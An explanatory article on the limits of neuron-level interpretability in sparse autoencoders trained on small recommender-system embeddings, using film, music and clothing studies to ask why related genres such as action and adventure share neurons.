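# Limits of neuron-level interpretability in sparse autoencoders trained on small embeddings

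## Sparse autoencoders, small embeddings and shared neurons

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites another model's internal numbers in a form that people may be able to read. Models that recommend films, classify images or write text represent each item as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a single number in the list rarely means anything on its own. The autoencoder converts the embedding into the activity of a set of neurons, most of them inactive for any given item, and then rebuilds the embedding from the active ones. Researchers hope that each neuron will be monosemantic, meaning it stands for one concept, such as horror films or electronic music. The method became popular in the study of large language models, and researchers have since applied it to recommender systems, whose embeddings are often much shorter, sometimes only 20 numbers per film.

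With embeddings this small, sparse autoencoders only partly succeed in giving each concept its own neuron. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) trained a film recommender whose internal vectors have 64 numbers, then trained an autoencoder with 2,048 neurons on those vectors. For each genre, they looked for the neuron whose activity correlates most strongly with the genre label. The best neuron for horror has a correlation of 0.71 and fires on 89% of the horror entries in the viewing records. The best neuron for adventure has a correlation of only 0.31, fires on 42% of the adventure entries, and also correlates with the action label. It is a shared neuron, meaning one that fires for two or more concepts that people consider distinct.

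Adventure does not have a neuron to itself. At first sight, a shortage of neurons does not seem to be the cause, since there are more than two thousand of them and only 19 genre labels. The cause could lie in how the embedding was made, in how the autoencoder was trained, or in the words "action" and "adventure" themselves. To see how, we need to follow a film through the whole procedure.

### From viewing records to an embedding

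The simplest way to produce such embeddings is matrix factorization. It starts from a large table with a row for each user, a column for each film, and a mark wherever a user has watched a film. Nearly all cells are empty. The method gives each user a vector u and each film a vector v, both containing d numbers, where d is the embedding width. It predicts whether the user will watch the film from the dot product u·v, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) worked with clothes sold on Amazon and set d to 20, a choice they describe as arbitrary.

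Training proceeds by small corrections. The dot product passes through a sigmoid function σ, which squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1. For a film that the user did watch, the probability should be near 1. For contrast, the training procedure also draws random pairs of users and films with no recorded interaction, and there the probability should be near 0. Apart from a penalty that keeps all the numbers small, the correction to a film's vector is simple to write down:

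- after a watched pair, add η(1 − σ(u·v))·u to v;
- after a random unwatched pair, subtract ησ(u·v)·u from v,

where η is a small step size. So a film's embedding consists of bits of the vectors of people who watched it, minus bits of the vectors of people who did not. Nothing else goes in. The genre label, the plot and the title play no part, and two films with the same audience drift towards the same vector even if every critic files them under different genres.

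Klenitskiy and colleagues use a more elaborate recommender, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that takes in a user's films in order and predicts the next one. The 64 numbers are its internal state at one step of that sequence, so the same film can have somewhat different vectors in different viewing histories. Genre can still affect the vectors only through users' behaviour.

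### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be an embedding with d numbers. A sparse autoencoder with m neurons consists of two steps and a training objective:

- encoder: h = ReLU(Wx + b)
- decoder: x̂ = Vh + c
- loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of h)

W has one row of d numbers for each neuron, and b has one threshold term for each. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so h is a list of m non-negative activations. Each neuron has its own direction in V, which it adds to the reconstruction x̂ in proportion to its activation, and c is a constant offset. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, weighted by λ, that pushes most activations to zero.

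In a toy example with d = 2 and m = 3, an action film has the embedding x = (0.9, 0.3). The three rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), every entry of b is −0.2, the decoder uses the same three directions, and c is zero. The neurons' values before ReLU are 0.7, 0.1 and −0.98, so h = (0.7, 0.1, 0). The decoder returns 0.7·(1, 0) + 0.1·(0, 1) = (0.7, 0.1). Each coordinate is off by 0.2, so the squared error is 0.08. With λ = 0.1, the activity penalty is 0.1·(0.7 + 0.1) = 0.08, and the total loss is 0.16.

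An adventure film with a similar audience has the embedding (0.8, 0.4) and activations (0.6, 0.2, 0). The same two neurons fire for both films, in slightly different proportions, and neuron 1 is the stronger each time. The third neuron does not fire for either. Evidently, a spare neuron prevents sharing only if its direction lowers the loss. The loss has no term for concepts and falls when the reconstruction improves or activity drops. Whether a separate neuron for adventure would lower the loss depends on how far apart the two kinds of film lie and how often each occurs.

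A Top-K autoencoder limits how many neurons can be active instead of penalizing activity. It keeps the k largest positive activations and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, the toy action film becomes (0.7, 0, 0) and the adventure film (0.6, 0, 0), so they differ only in how strongly the first neuron fires. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another difference between ReLU and Top-K neurons. A ReLU neuron fires on every input on one side of a flat boundary, regardless of what the other neurons do. A Top-K neuron's score must also be among the k highest, so it may be inactive on an adventure film only because other neurons scored higher, even though its own score is positive.

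L0, the usual measure of sparsity, is the average number of neurons active on one input. At the setting that Klenitskiy and colleagues chose (λ = 0.1), L0 is 102, which is 5% of the 2,048 neurons but more than the 64 numbers in the vector being reconstructed. Tripling λ lowers L0 to 9.3, but the reconstruction then captures only 68% of the variance, down from 96%, and recommendations made from it are less accurate.

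### Two meanings of "small"

The embedding width d and the number of neurons m, also called the dictionary size, are easy to confuse, and papers use the terms and symbols inconsistently. Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, use "embedding width" for the width of the autoencoder, while Zhang and colleagues write d for the number of neurons. Whoever trains the recommender fixes d, and whoever trains the autoencoder then chooses m and can change it without changing the embedding.

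Sparse autoencoders for language models normally have many more neurons (m) than the embedding has numbers (d), and *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents this as part of the basic design. Recommender studies vary more. *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (Arviv, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) used 22 neurons for film embeddings of 20 numbers, but only 70 for music embeddings of 100. Klenitskiy and colleagues combine a narrow embedding with 32 times as many neurons. If both studies find a shared neuron, the autoencoder may have too few neurons in the first case, while the embedding may be too narrow in the second. Training a larger autoencoder tests only the first explanation.

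### Superposition

Superposition is the reason for wanting more neurons than dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces it as the representation of more features than a network has dimensions. A space with d dimensions has room for at most d directions at right angles to one another, so if a model has to represent more than d concepts, some of their directions must overlap. A reading of one concept then picks up part of another. For example, if the directions for "western" and "war film" have a cosine of 0.3, a pure western of strength 1 will also register as a war film of strength 0.3. Shi and colleagues call this interference.

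Sparsity makes interference tolerable because, when few concepts are present at a time, the interference is mostly rare and weak, and a threshold can remove it. The −0.2 in the toy encoder, for example, would remove anything below 0.2. Shi and colleagues give an extreme case in which two features are stored in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, whereas any purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

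An embedding of 20 numbers has only 20 perpendicular directions, so giving each of the 19 genre labels its own would leave one for decade, language and popularity combined. But the superposition argument relies on only one or a few concepts being present at a time, and films can have several genres at once. Superposition was also meant to explain neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as the cellphones and rulers in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025). Action and adventure are related, and many films are both, so their sharing a neuron may not have the same cause.

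### Labels

The autoencoder's neurons have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers usually collect the items that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common, often now with a language model. Arviv and colleagues used GPT-4.5. Alfasi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the names and shop categories of each neuron's top 25 items.

Alfasi and colleagues told the language model to answer "No clear concept" only if it could find no stable broad theme, and to add a more specific subtype whenever a label resembled an earlier one. Both rules bias the labels, because a neuron that covers dresses and shoes can pass as "women's clothing", and two neurons with the same function will get different names. Alfasi and colleagues also warn of biases from the language model and suggest human annotation as a check.

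Klenitskiy and colleagues searched in the opposite direction, from a known concept to its best neuron. This method assigns every genre a neuron, however poor the match, and can assign two genres the same one, as it did for animation and children's films. Zhang and colleagues show that the two directions need not agree, because a neuron may be among those that cover every tiger and also fire on cars. They add that a neuron's set of items can count as a concept in its own right, so whether a neuron is "shared" always depends on the human vocabulary. Some sharing is only a quirk of that vocabulary. Spišák and colleagues trained an autoencoder on embeddings of 1,024 numbers, which is not small, and one neuron that hardly needs repair is the most specific match for the tags "superhero", "super-hero" and "comic book".

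### Scores

Purity is the share of a neuron's top-activating items that carry the concept's label. For their film embeddings from matrix factorization, Arviv and colleagues report a purity of 0.90 for the action neuron over its top 10 films and 0.60 over its top 50. The adventure neuron has a purity of 0.80 over its top 10 films and 0.70 over its top 50.

Purity is a poor way to detect shared neurons, because one film can carry two genre labels. A single neuron could score 0.90 for action and 0.80 for adventure on the same ten films if at least seven of them were both. Purity also ignores the films on which the neuron is inactive. Klenitskiy and colleagues account for these with a separate measure, sensitivity, which is the fraction of a genre's entries on which the neuron is active. The 42% for adventure is a sensitivity. A purity of 0.5 would be close to chance for drama, which covers 47%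 of the entries in their viewing data, but far above chance for horror, which covers under 7%. Purity also depends on the quality of the labels. Arviv and colleagues attribute some of their lower values to labelling noise, ambiguous genres and missing annotations, and mention a crime neuron that fires on films with a crime theme but no crime label.

The monosemanticity score, which Pach and colleagues devised for images, needs no labels. It measures how similar the items that activate a neuron are to one another:

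score = Σ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢaⱼ, over all pairs of different items i and j,

where aᵢ is the neuron's activation on item i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of the two items. Take three films with activations 1, 0.8 and 0.2, where the first two have a similarity of 0.9 and the third resembles them at only 0.1 and 0.2. The plain average of the similarities is 0.40, but the score is 0.67, since the pair that activates the neuron strongly dominates. (The formula as Pach and colleagues print it divides by the number of pairs, which would push any rarely active neuron towards zero. Their description of a weighted average, and their scores of 0.9 for neurons that respond to koalas or hockey, fit the version above.)

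Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgment with 1,000 questions, each showing two sets of images. People picked the higher-scoring set as more uniform in 79% of cases, but in only 56% when the scores differed by less than 0.1.

The similarity measure is the weak point when the score is applied to shared neurons. Pach and colleagues took similarities from a separate image model, but Alfasi and colleagues took them from the embedding under study. This makes their score nearly useless for the question about action and adventure, because a neuron that fires for both genres will score high if the embedding does not separate them. A neuron with a clear label can also score low. One of their neurons, labelled women's apparel, has one of the lowest scores of the 50 because its items are scattered across the embedding. The scores Alfasi and colleagues report range only from about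 0.075 to 0.201. Similarities from different models are not strictly comparable, but people could barely tell image sets apart at gaps of that size. Both Alfasi and colleagues and Arviv and colleagues also tuned their autoencoders to maximise a score of this type, so it is not an independent check on the result.

### Four explanations

A shared neuron for action and adventure may therefore have any of four causes. The embedding may have too few dimensions to give the two genres distinguishable directions. The autoencoder may have too few neurons, so that it mixes correlated concepts into one (feature hedging), or it may have lost working neurons in training. The data may not separate the genres, if the same people watch both. Or the genres may be so vague that informed people would disagree about which films belong to each.

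Several of these explanations can hold at once, and some make others more likely. When two genres have heavily overlapping audiences, matrix factorization places them close together at any embedding width. A narrow embedding may then lose the small remaining difference, and an autoencoder with too few neurons gains almost nothing by using one to represent that difference.

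## What sparse autoencoders found in embeddings of films, music and clothes

Each of the four explanations has to fit the results of training sparse autoencoders on real recommenders. The most detailed results for very small embeddings come from Arviv and colleagues, who applied the same procedure to two recommenders, matrix factorization (MF) and neural collaborative filtering (NCF). Like MF, NCF gives every user and every film a vector of 20 numbers, but it replaces the dot product with a small neural network that takes both vectors and returns the probability that the user will watch the film. They trained both recommenders on MovieLens 1M, a public collection of about a million film ratings, and counted every rated film as watched, whatever the rating. They then trained an autoencoder with 22 neurons for each recommender.

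This autoencoder's loss includes an extra term that rises if the frozen recommender predicts different probabilities when given the rebuilt vectors instead of the originals. Preserving a difference between two films therefore does little to lower the loss if that difference doesn't affect the recommendations. Another penalty, based on how often each neuron fires, is meant to keep all 22 neurons in use.

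### Genres and decades in 20 numbers

For some of the neurons, Arviv and colleagues report these purities (the share of the top films that carry the label):

| Neuron | MF, top 10 | MF, top 50 | NCF, top 10 | NCF, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.90 | 0.60 | no neuron | no neuron |
| Adventure | 0.80 | 0.70 | no neuron | no neuron |
| 1990s action | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Animation | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
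| Children's | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Comedy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 1990s comedy | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Drama | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 1990s drama | 0.90 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Horror | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Nine of the top 10 films for MF's action neuron are action films, but only four of the next ten are, and only 30 of the top 50. Another neuron of the same autoencoder specialises in action films of the 1990s, and 47 of its top 50 films fit that description. The embedding, with only 20 numbers, therefore separates some action films from everything else, and the autoencoder picks them out, but the autoencoder lacks a clean neuron for action in general. Perhaps the 1990s neuron covers that decade's action films and leaves the general neuron with a mixed remainder, or perhaps 1990s action films have a more distinct audience than older ones. The purities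 alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

In NCF, no neuron matches action or adventure in general, although the neuron for 1990s action is even purer than in MF. The two recommenders also differ in how fine-grained their neurons are. For comedy and drama, the general neurons are purer than the 1990s neurons in MF but less pure in NCF. NCF also has a neuron for 1980s comedy, which MF lacks.

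MovieLens 1M has 18 genre labels, fewer than the 22 neurons, but only 11 genres have a neuron in MF and nine in NCF. Nothing in the loss requires neurons to represent genres. Several other neurons respond to films from a particular period, and one in each autoencoder responds to popularity. The ten films that activate this neuron most rank, on average, around the top 4% by popularity in MF and the top 1% in NCF.

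### Errors in the labels

Arviv and colleagues did not test whether noisy labels, ambiguous genres or missing annotations lower the purities. Their only ablation (an experiment that removes or weakens part of a method) varied the weight of the extra loss term. At a weight of zero, recommendations made from the rebuilt vectors matched the original recommendations poorly. The match improved as the weight rose, and the monosemanticity score peaked at intermediate weights.

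Their figures do allow a partial check, however, since the labels are the same for both recommenders. Only four of the top ten films of MF's animation neuron carry the animation label, whereas all ten do in NCF. Wrong or missing labels would be expected to lower the purity in NCF as well. Nor can the narrow embedding or the small number of neurons be the whole reason, because NCF has the same 20 numbers and 22 neurons. For crime, by contrast, purity over the top 50 is about one half in both (0.52 and 0.48), and there missing labels are a plausible cause. (A few of the printed purities cannot be simple counts. MF's animation neuron, for instance, has a purity of 0.38 over 20 films, which would be 7.6 films. The gap between 0.40 and 1.00 is too wide for an error of that size to matter.)

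Chance could also explain some of the gap. Autoencoder training usually starts from random weights, and Arviv and colleagues report only one autoencoder for each combination of recommender and dataset. Klenitskiy and colleagues found that their average genre correlation varied between runs, so they averaged five runs for each setting.

### Music with fewer neurons than dimensions

For data from the music service Last.FM, Arviv and colleagues used embeddings of 100 numbers per artist and raised the number of neurons to 70, because musical preferences are more diverse. But the number of neurons per embedding dimension fell from 1.1 to 0.7. Seventy decoder directions span at most 70 of the 100 dimensions, so the autoencoder has to discard some information even if all its neurons fire at once, unless the embeddings barely use the other 30. Under the superposition argument, an autoencoder needs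 more neurons than dimensions, and this one has fewer.

Even so, the MF version has neurons for nine genres. The rock and metal neurons still have a purity of 0.92 over their top 50 artists, and the hardcore neuron has 0.96. Purity falls from 0.90 over the top 20 to 0.56 over the top 50 for country, and from 0.90 to 0.60 for reggae. These drops are hard to interpret because a genre with fewer than 50 artists in the data can't reach a purity of 1 over the top 50. If the data had only 28 country artists, for example, the maximum would be 0.56.

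Subgenres such as dance, house and techno share the electronic neuron, since they appear among the tags of its top 50 artists. Trance has its own neuron in MF but not in NCF.

Arviv and colleagues also tested a Matryoshka structure with four levels, each adding a quarter of the neurons. The first level must reconstruct the embedding on its own, then the first two together, and so on. Early neurons should therefore learn general concepts and later ones refinements. The structure made little difference for films, which the researchers attribute to the modest variety of film genres. For music, early neurons responded to mainstream electronic music or metal, and later ones to niches such as Nordic melodic death metal and the dream pop of the early 2010s. A dictionary of 70 neurons can therefore hold some very narrow concepts, though Arviv and colleagues report no purities for these.

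### Clothes and broad neurons

The results for clothing are less favourable. Alfasi and colleagues also represented each item with 20 numbers, but they had 182,207 products, compared with a few thousand films in MovieLens 1M. Their Matryoshka autoencoder has 50 neurons in ten nested groups (the first five, the first ten, and so on up to all 50). The first 22 neurons, numbered 0 to 21, have only broad labels such as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", which fits almost anything in the data. Neurons 22 to 35 lean somewhat towards men's or women's products. Only the last 14 have more specific labels, such as types of women's apparel, footwear or accessories.

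Some of this gradient may come from the labelling rule, which required a more specific subtype whenever a label resembled an earlier one. If Alfasi and colleagues labelled the neurons in numerical order, the rule would favour broad labels for early neurons and narrower ones for later neurons, whatever the neurons responded to. However, the monosemanticity scores do not depend on the labels and follow a similar pattern. The five highest scores (0.183 to 0.201) belong to neurons between 36 and 44, and the three lowest to neurons 0, 1 and 3.

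Neuron 3, the women's apparel neuron with the low score, does not fit the gradient well. It is among the first 22 neurons, which supposedly have no specific labels, yet Alfasi and colleagues list it with five later neurons as evidence that women's clothing appears only late in the dictionary. Its products may be scattered across the embedding because many different kinds of customer buy women's clothes. If so, a category that shoppers easily recognize would not correspond to any single region of the embedding.

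Changing these six neurons has only a small effect on recommendations. When Alfasi and colleagues halved the neurons' activations for 50 users, the share of recommended products that were women's fell from 53% to 52%. When they multiplied the activations by 1.5, it rose to 54%. Much of what the recommender has learned about women's clothing probably lies in other neurons.

The embedding may hold little detail. Customers had rated only about eight products each on average, and when Alfasi and colleagues made top-ten lists from the rebuilt embeddings, roughly one recommendation in 800 was correct. They also trained a plain autoencoder with 50 neurons, but compared it with the nested one only on recommendations, so it is unclear whether the nested training produced the broad neurons or whether any autoencoder would have produced them from this embedding.

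### Fine distinctions without broad ones

Klenitskiy and colleagues tried far more neurons per dimension, using from 64 to about 8,000 neurons on embeddings of 64 numbers. For each genre, they measured the correlation between the genre and its best neuron. The average over the 19 genres was stable above 256 neurons. With 2,048 neurons it was 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best of the transformer's own 64 numbers, although a classifier trained with genre labels on the same vectors did much better than both. Most of the best neurons correlated with one genre or with two similar ones. Thriller and mystery shared a neuron, as did animation and children's films. Adventure was the only genre for which the autoencoder had no clear advantage over the original 64 numbers.

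The same autoencoder makes much finer distinctions elsewhere. It has a neuron for Japanese animation, one for films from around 2004 and 2005, one for the *Star Wars* series, and separate neurons for Episode I and Episode IV. Neurons also match actors and directors better than they match genres, with average correlations of 0.51 and 0.52 for the 20 most frequent of each. A lack of space in the dictionary is therefore an unlikely reason that adventure has no good neuron. A neuron for one very popular film probably lowers the reconstruction error more than one that separates action from adventure would.

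Klenitskiy and colleagues suggest that action, drama and adventure do badly because they are broad and loosely defined, and appear too often in too many contexts. Frequency alone does not explain the pattern, because science fiction and crime are about equally common (18% and 20% of entries) but have best correlations of 0.64 and 0.29, respectively. They did not measure how much people agree on what belongs to each genre, which would indicate how loosely it is defined.

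Klenitskiy and colleagues repeated the analysis on Music4All, a collection of songs and listening histories. K-pop has a neuron with a correlation of 0.88. Related genres again overlap. The rap neuron also correlates with hip hop, the synthpop neuron with electropop, and the rock neuron with alternative and indie rock. Pop covers 45% of the entries, but its best neuron reaches only 0.23, well below the best of the original 64 numbers. The researchers attribute this to each neuron capturing only part of such a broad genre.

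Music genres may separate more cleanly when the embedding draws on the music itself. *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (2026) describes sparse embeddings learned from audio and lyrics as well as listening data. For each of 100 genres, at least one dimension correlates with that genre more strongly than with any other. This test was easier, though, because the researchers kept only the least popular genre label of each track, which removed the overlap between labels.

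### Shared neurons in wide embeddings

Shared neurons occur in wide embeddings as well as narrow ones, so width is not the obvious explanation for them. Spišák and colleagues trained one recommender, ELSA, with embeddings of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, and another, MultVAE, with 256, 512 and 1,024. They trained 288 autoencoders to measure how well sparse neurons can rebuild these embeddings. They studied what the neurons mean only for embeddings of 1,024 numbers, using autoencoders with 8,192 neurons, of which 16 could be active at a time. Even at that width, one neuron is the best match for three tags, "space action", "space adventure" and "classic sci-fi".

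Spišák and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The autoencoder may be too small or may have lost neurons in training, the data on users' behaviour may not capture such fine differences, or the concepts may be vague. They think the most likely cause is vagueness combined with popularity. The first *Star Wars* film (1977) carries all three tags and accounts for over 0.6% of all tag assignments in the data. Since they match tags to neurons through the films, one heavily tagged film can tie several tags to the same neuron. Some of the sharing would then come from the matching method, and the neuron may be more specific than it appears from its three tags. Repeating the matching without *Star Wars* would be a simple test, but Spišák and colleagues do not report one.

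Another neuron is the best match for five tags: "fbi", "hannibal lecter" and the names of three actors. All five are associated with the films about the killer Hannibal Lecter, and "hannibal lecter" is also the tag that describes the neuron best. This neuron therefore represents one narrow concept that has five tags in the data. The space neuron may be a similar case, or it may combine three kinds of film that viewers would consider distinct. Counting tags is not enough to determine which.

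### The same data with a different recommender

Two recommenders trained on the same data can also yield different ranges of concepts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used user embeddings of 64 numbers and autoencoders with 1,024 neurons, eight of them active at a time. They compared BPRMF, a form of matrix factorization trained to rank items, with SASRec, a transformer that predicts the next item in a sequence. To describe each neuron, they took the most characteristic term from the titles and categories of the items that activate it. They then kept the descriptions that passed a check on new examples, and counted how many labels in the data appeared among them:

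| Labels found | BPRMF | SASRec |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres (MovieLens 1M) | 17 | 16 |
| Music tags (Last.FM) | 61 | 109 |
| Artists (Last.FM) | 35 | 60 |
| Albums (Last.FM) | 125 | 182 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the more accurate recommender encodes a greater variety of concepts. The music results support this, but the film results do not. SASRec is also much more accurate on the film data, yet its neurons cover one fewer genre. With only 18 genres, the count may be too coarse to show a difference.

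The count is also little help in judging whether labels share a neuron, because a label counts as found if it matches a description, whatever else the neuron responds to. One SASRec neuron, for example, has *Aladdin*, *Antz* and *Robin Hood* among its top films, and all three carry both the animation and the children's label. The check on new examples is fairly strict. On a grocery dataset, where a language model wrote the descriptions, 157 of SASRec's 1,004 distinct descriptions passed, as did 110 of BPRMF's 1,009. Three experts gave the descriptions an average relevance of 3.89 out of 4, but they saw only 100 cases, all from neurons that had scored above the threshold for this check.

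On the film data, Klenitskiy and colleagues also trained BERT4Rec, a different type of transformer with the same embedding width, and the average genre correlation was 0.29 instead of 0.44. Raising the activation of its supposed western neuron increased the share of war films in the recommendations and hardly affected westerns, so the neuron was actually a war neuron. Spišák and colleagues tried to steer recommendations towards a tag by boosting the neuron that best represented it. This worked for ELSA but failed completely for MultVAE, which had the same embedding width and number of neurons, because too many tags shared the same best neuron. Together with the difference between MF and NCF, these results make it unlikely that embedding width and dictionary size alone determine which concepts share a neuron.

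### What varied together

The table lists what the researchers changed when they examined what the neurons mean, and leaves out experiments that measured only reconstruction or recommendations.

| Study | Data | Embedding width (d) | Neurons (m) | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arviv and colleagues | films | 20 | 22 | recommender, weight of the extra loss term |
| Arviv and colleagues | music | 100 | 70 | recommender |
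| Alfasi and colleagues | clothes | 20 | 50 | nothing |
| Klenitskiy and colleagues | films, music | 64 | 64 to about 8,000 | number of neurons, activity penalty, recommender |
| Spišák and colleagues | films | 1,024 | 8,192 | recommender, reconstruction loss |
| Wang and colleagues | groceries, films, music, local businesses | 64 | 1,024 | number of active neurons, recommender |

None of the five studies separately varies all four of embedding width, number of neurons, data and labels. Klenitskiy and colleagues vary the number of neurons alone, but only at a width of 64 and only for an average over all genres, which could stay level while scores for individual genres rise or fall. Arviv and colleagues change the width, the number of neurons and the data all at once when they move from films to music.

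Comparisons between studies are also hard to interpret. On MovieLens 1M, Arviv and colleagues found MF neurons for 11 genres, and Wang and colleagues found BPRMF neurons for 17. Wang and colleagues used embeddings three times as wide and over 40 times as many neurons. But they also analysed users instead of films, ignored ratings below 4, and used a different rule for counting a genre as found. Any of these differences could explain the six extra genres.

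Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, isolated the effect of embedding width using synthetic customers. They defined 75 types of shopper, such as "dog lover" and "new parent", assigned two to six of them to each of 100,000 users, and had a language model write matching purchase histories. A text model turned each product into a vector, and averaging the vectors for a user's purchases gave an embedding of 768 numbers. The researchers then projected these embeddings onto between 16 and 128 random directions. Autoencoders recovered most of the 75 types at every width, including widths far below 75.

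This counts against the idea that a narrow embedding always forces concepts to share neurons, but it does not settle whether that happens with film genres. The purchase histories were designed to contain the 75 types, whereas viewing records may barely distinguish action from adventure. A random projection also treats all directions alike, while a recommender trained with only 20 numbers keeps whatever best predicts behaviour and may drop the difference between two genres altogether. A direct test would train the same recommender on the same ratings at several widths and examine the neurons each time. Spišák and colleagues trained recommenders at several widths, none below 256, and examined the neurons at only one.

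## First explanation: the embedding has too few dimensions

An embedding of 20 numbers may have too few dimensions to keep every concept separate. Films that viewers can easily tell apart would then lie so close together, or be arranged in such a way, that no neuron could fire on only one kind. The best argument for this explanation combines the geometric limits on what a neuron can do with a given arrangement of films and the way a recommender behaves when it has too few dimensions.

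### What one neuron can isolate

Because a ReLU neuron fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary, Zhang and colleagues were able to prove exactly when one neuron can isolate a concept, meaning that it fires on all of the concept's items and on no others. Their condition uses convex hulls. The convex hull of some points is the smallest region that contains them and every straight line between them. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. One neuron can isolate a concept exactly when the convex hull of the concept's items has no point in common with the convex hull of all other items. (For infinite sets, the second hull has to include its edge.)

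A neuron's score, its value before ReLU, is w·x + b, so the score of an average of several items is the average of their scores. If the score is positive on every adventure film, it is positive throughout their hull, and if it is zero or negative on every other film, it is zero or negative throughout the other hull. A point in both hulls would need a score that is both positive and not positive, so no neuron can separate the two groups if their hulls meet. If the hulls do not meet, they are separated by a boundary halfway between their two closest points, at right angles to the line that joins those points.

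Width matters because hulls that overlap in a narrow embedding may be separate in a wider one. Suppose the embedding has a single dimension, and three clusters of films lie at −1, 0 and 1. The hull of the two outer clusters runs from −1 to 1, so it contains the middle one. A neuron here fires on everything above some threshold or everything below it. Any neuron that fires on the middle cluster therefore also fires on at least one of the outer clusters, and more training cannot change this.

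Adding a second coordinate equal to the square of the first moves the clusters to (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). A neuron with w = (0, −1) and b = 0.5 has scores of −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so it fires only on the middle cluster.

The two coordinates x and x² are enough to separate any number of clusters along the line. For a cluster at a, the expression r² − (x − a)² is positive only within a distance r of a. It equals 2a·x − x² + (r² − a²), which is a weighted sum of x and x² plus a constant, so a neuron can compute it as its score. But the differences in score between neighbouring clusters shrink as more clusters are added to the same range. With three evenly spaced clusters between −1 and 1, the score drops by 1 from the middle cluster to its neighbours. With 19, it drops by only 0.012. Real films of one genre are scattered, so many of them would fall on the wrong side of the boundary. A narrow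 embedding is therefore more likely to make the gaps between concepts too small than to remove them entirely.

Zhang and colleagues also consider combinations of neurons, which count as firing only when all of their neurons fire. A combination can isolate a concept if and only if no other item lies inside the concept's hull or arbitrarily close to it. On the line, a neuron that fires above −0.5 and another that fires below 0.5 together isolate the middle cluster, although each is a shared neuron. Someone who examines neurons one at a time would miss this distinction, even though the embedding contains it.

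Combinations fail when other items lie within the concept's convex hull. For example, if the concept consists of the two outer clusters, the middle cluster lies between them. Adding x² as an extra dimension can help here too, because a neuron that fires when x² exceeds 0.5 picks out the two outer clusters.

The number of neurons sets a separate limit. If every concept has its own set of at most s neurons, then m neurons can represent at most

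C(m, 1) + C(m, 2) + … + C(m, s)

concepts, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j neurons from m. For the 22 neurons that Arviv and colleagues used on films, this gives 22 concepts with single neurons, 253 with up to two, and 1,793 with up to three. The embedding width does not appear in the formula. The count is also generous, because many of these combinations may never fire together or may pick out nothing of interest.

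These separation theorems apply to ReLU neurons. A Top-K neuron can isolate some clusters that a ReLU neuron cannot, because whether it fires also depends on the other neurons' scores. For example, if three neurons have scores x, −x and 0.5, and the autoencoder keeps only the highest, the first fires at x = 1, the second at x = −1 and the third at x = 0. Each of these three clusters has its own neuron, even in one dimension. The type of autoencoder therefore partly determines how much a narrow embedding forces clusters to share neurons.

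### Trained neurons on images and reviews

Zhang and colleagues compared the theory with trained autoencoders. They scored each neuron against a concept by F1, which combines precision (the share of the items that activate the neuron which belong to the concept) with recall (the share of the concept's items that activate the neuron). An F1 of 1 means a perfect match.

Their artificial data, which have eight clusters in two dimensions, come closest to a narrow embedding. One ReLU neuron matched a cluster at the edge perfectly. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single ReLU neuron scored 0.405, and seven together scored 0.887. With Top-K, the score rose from 0.441 for one neuron to 0.958 for three.

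The real data had many more dimensions. Imagenette contains photographs in ten classes, and the researchers represented each image token with 768 numbers. The Yelp data contain sentences from reviews with one to five stars, each represented with 1,536 numbers. To find easy and hard concepts, the researchers used labels to train a linear classifier to separate each class from all the others. Tench (a fish) and one-star reviews had the lowest error, and chain saws and four-star reviews had the highest. Four-star sentences may be hard to separate because they have close neighbours on both sides, the three-star and five-star sentences, like the middle cluster on the line.

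Even the easy concepts needed several ReLU neurons. In autoencoders with 16 times as many neurons as the embedding has dimensions, five neurons raised the score for tench from 0.446 to 0.768, and three raised the score for one-star reviews from 0.541 to 0.590. Across all settings, 13 of the 15 concepts reached their best ReLU score with more than one neuron. With both types of autoencoder included, however, a single Top-K neuron gave the best score for 12 of the 15 concepts and reached 0.98 for tench.

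The result for tench counts against the view that narrow embeddings cause shared neurons. The linear classifier made almost no errors on tench (about one in 100,000), so a ReLU neuron that nearly isolates the class must be possible, but the best one in that autoencoder scored 0.446. Across Imagenette, the linear classifier reached an F1 of about 0.998, compared with 0.897 for the best combinations of Top-K neurons and 0.752 for ReLU. The comparison favours the classifier, which learned from labels and was scored on its own training data. Still, the gap is large, and these embeddings are more than 30 times as wide as the film embeddings. The theorems establish which neurons could exist, but training lowers reconstruction error and activity and may never produce those neurons.

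The researchers also removed all tench images from the autoencoder's training data. A combination of the remaining neurons still identified tench with an F1 of 0.80. The embedding and even the autoencoder can therefore largely preserve a concept that has no neuron of its own.

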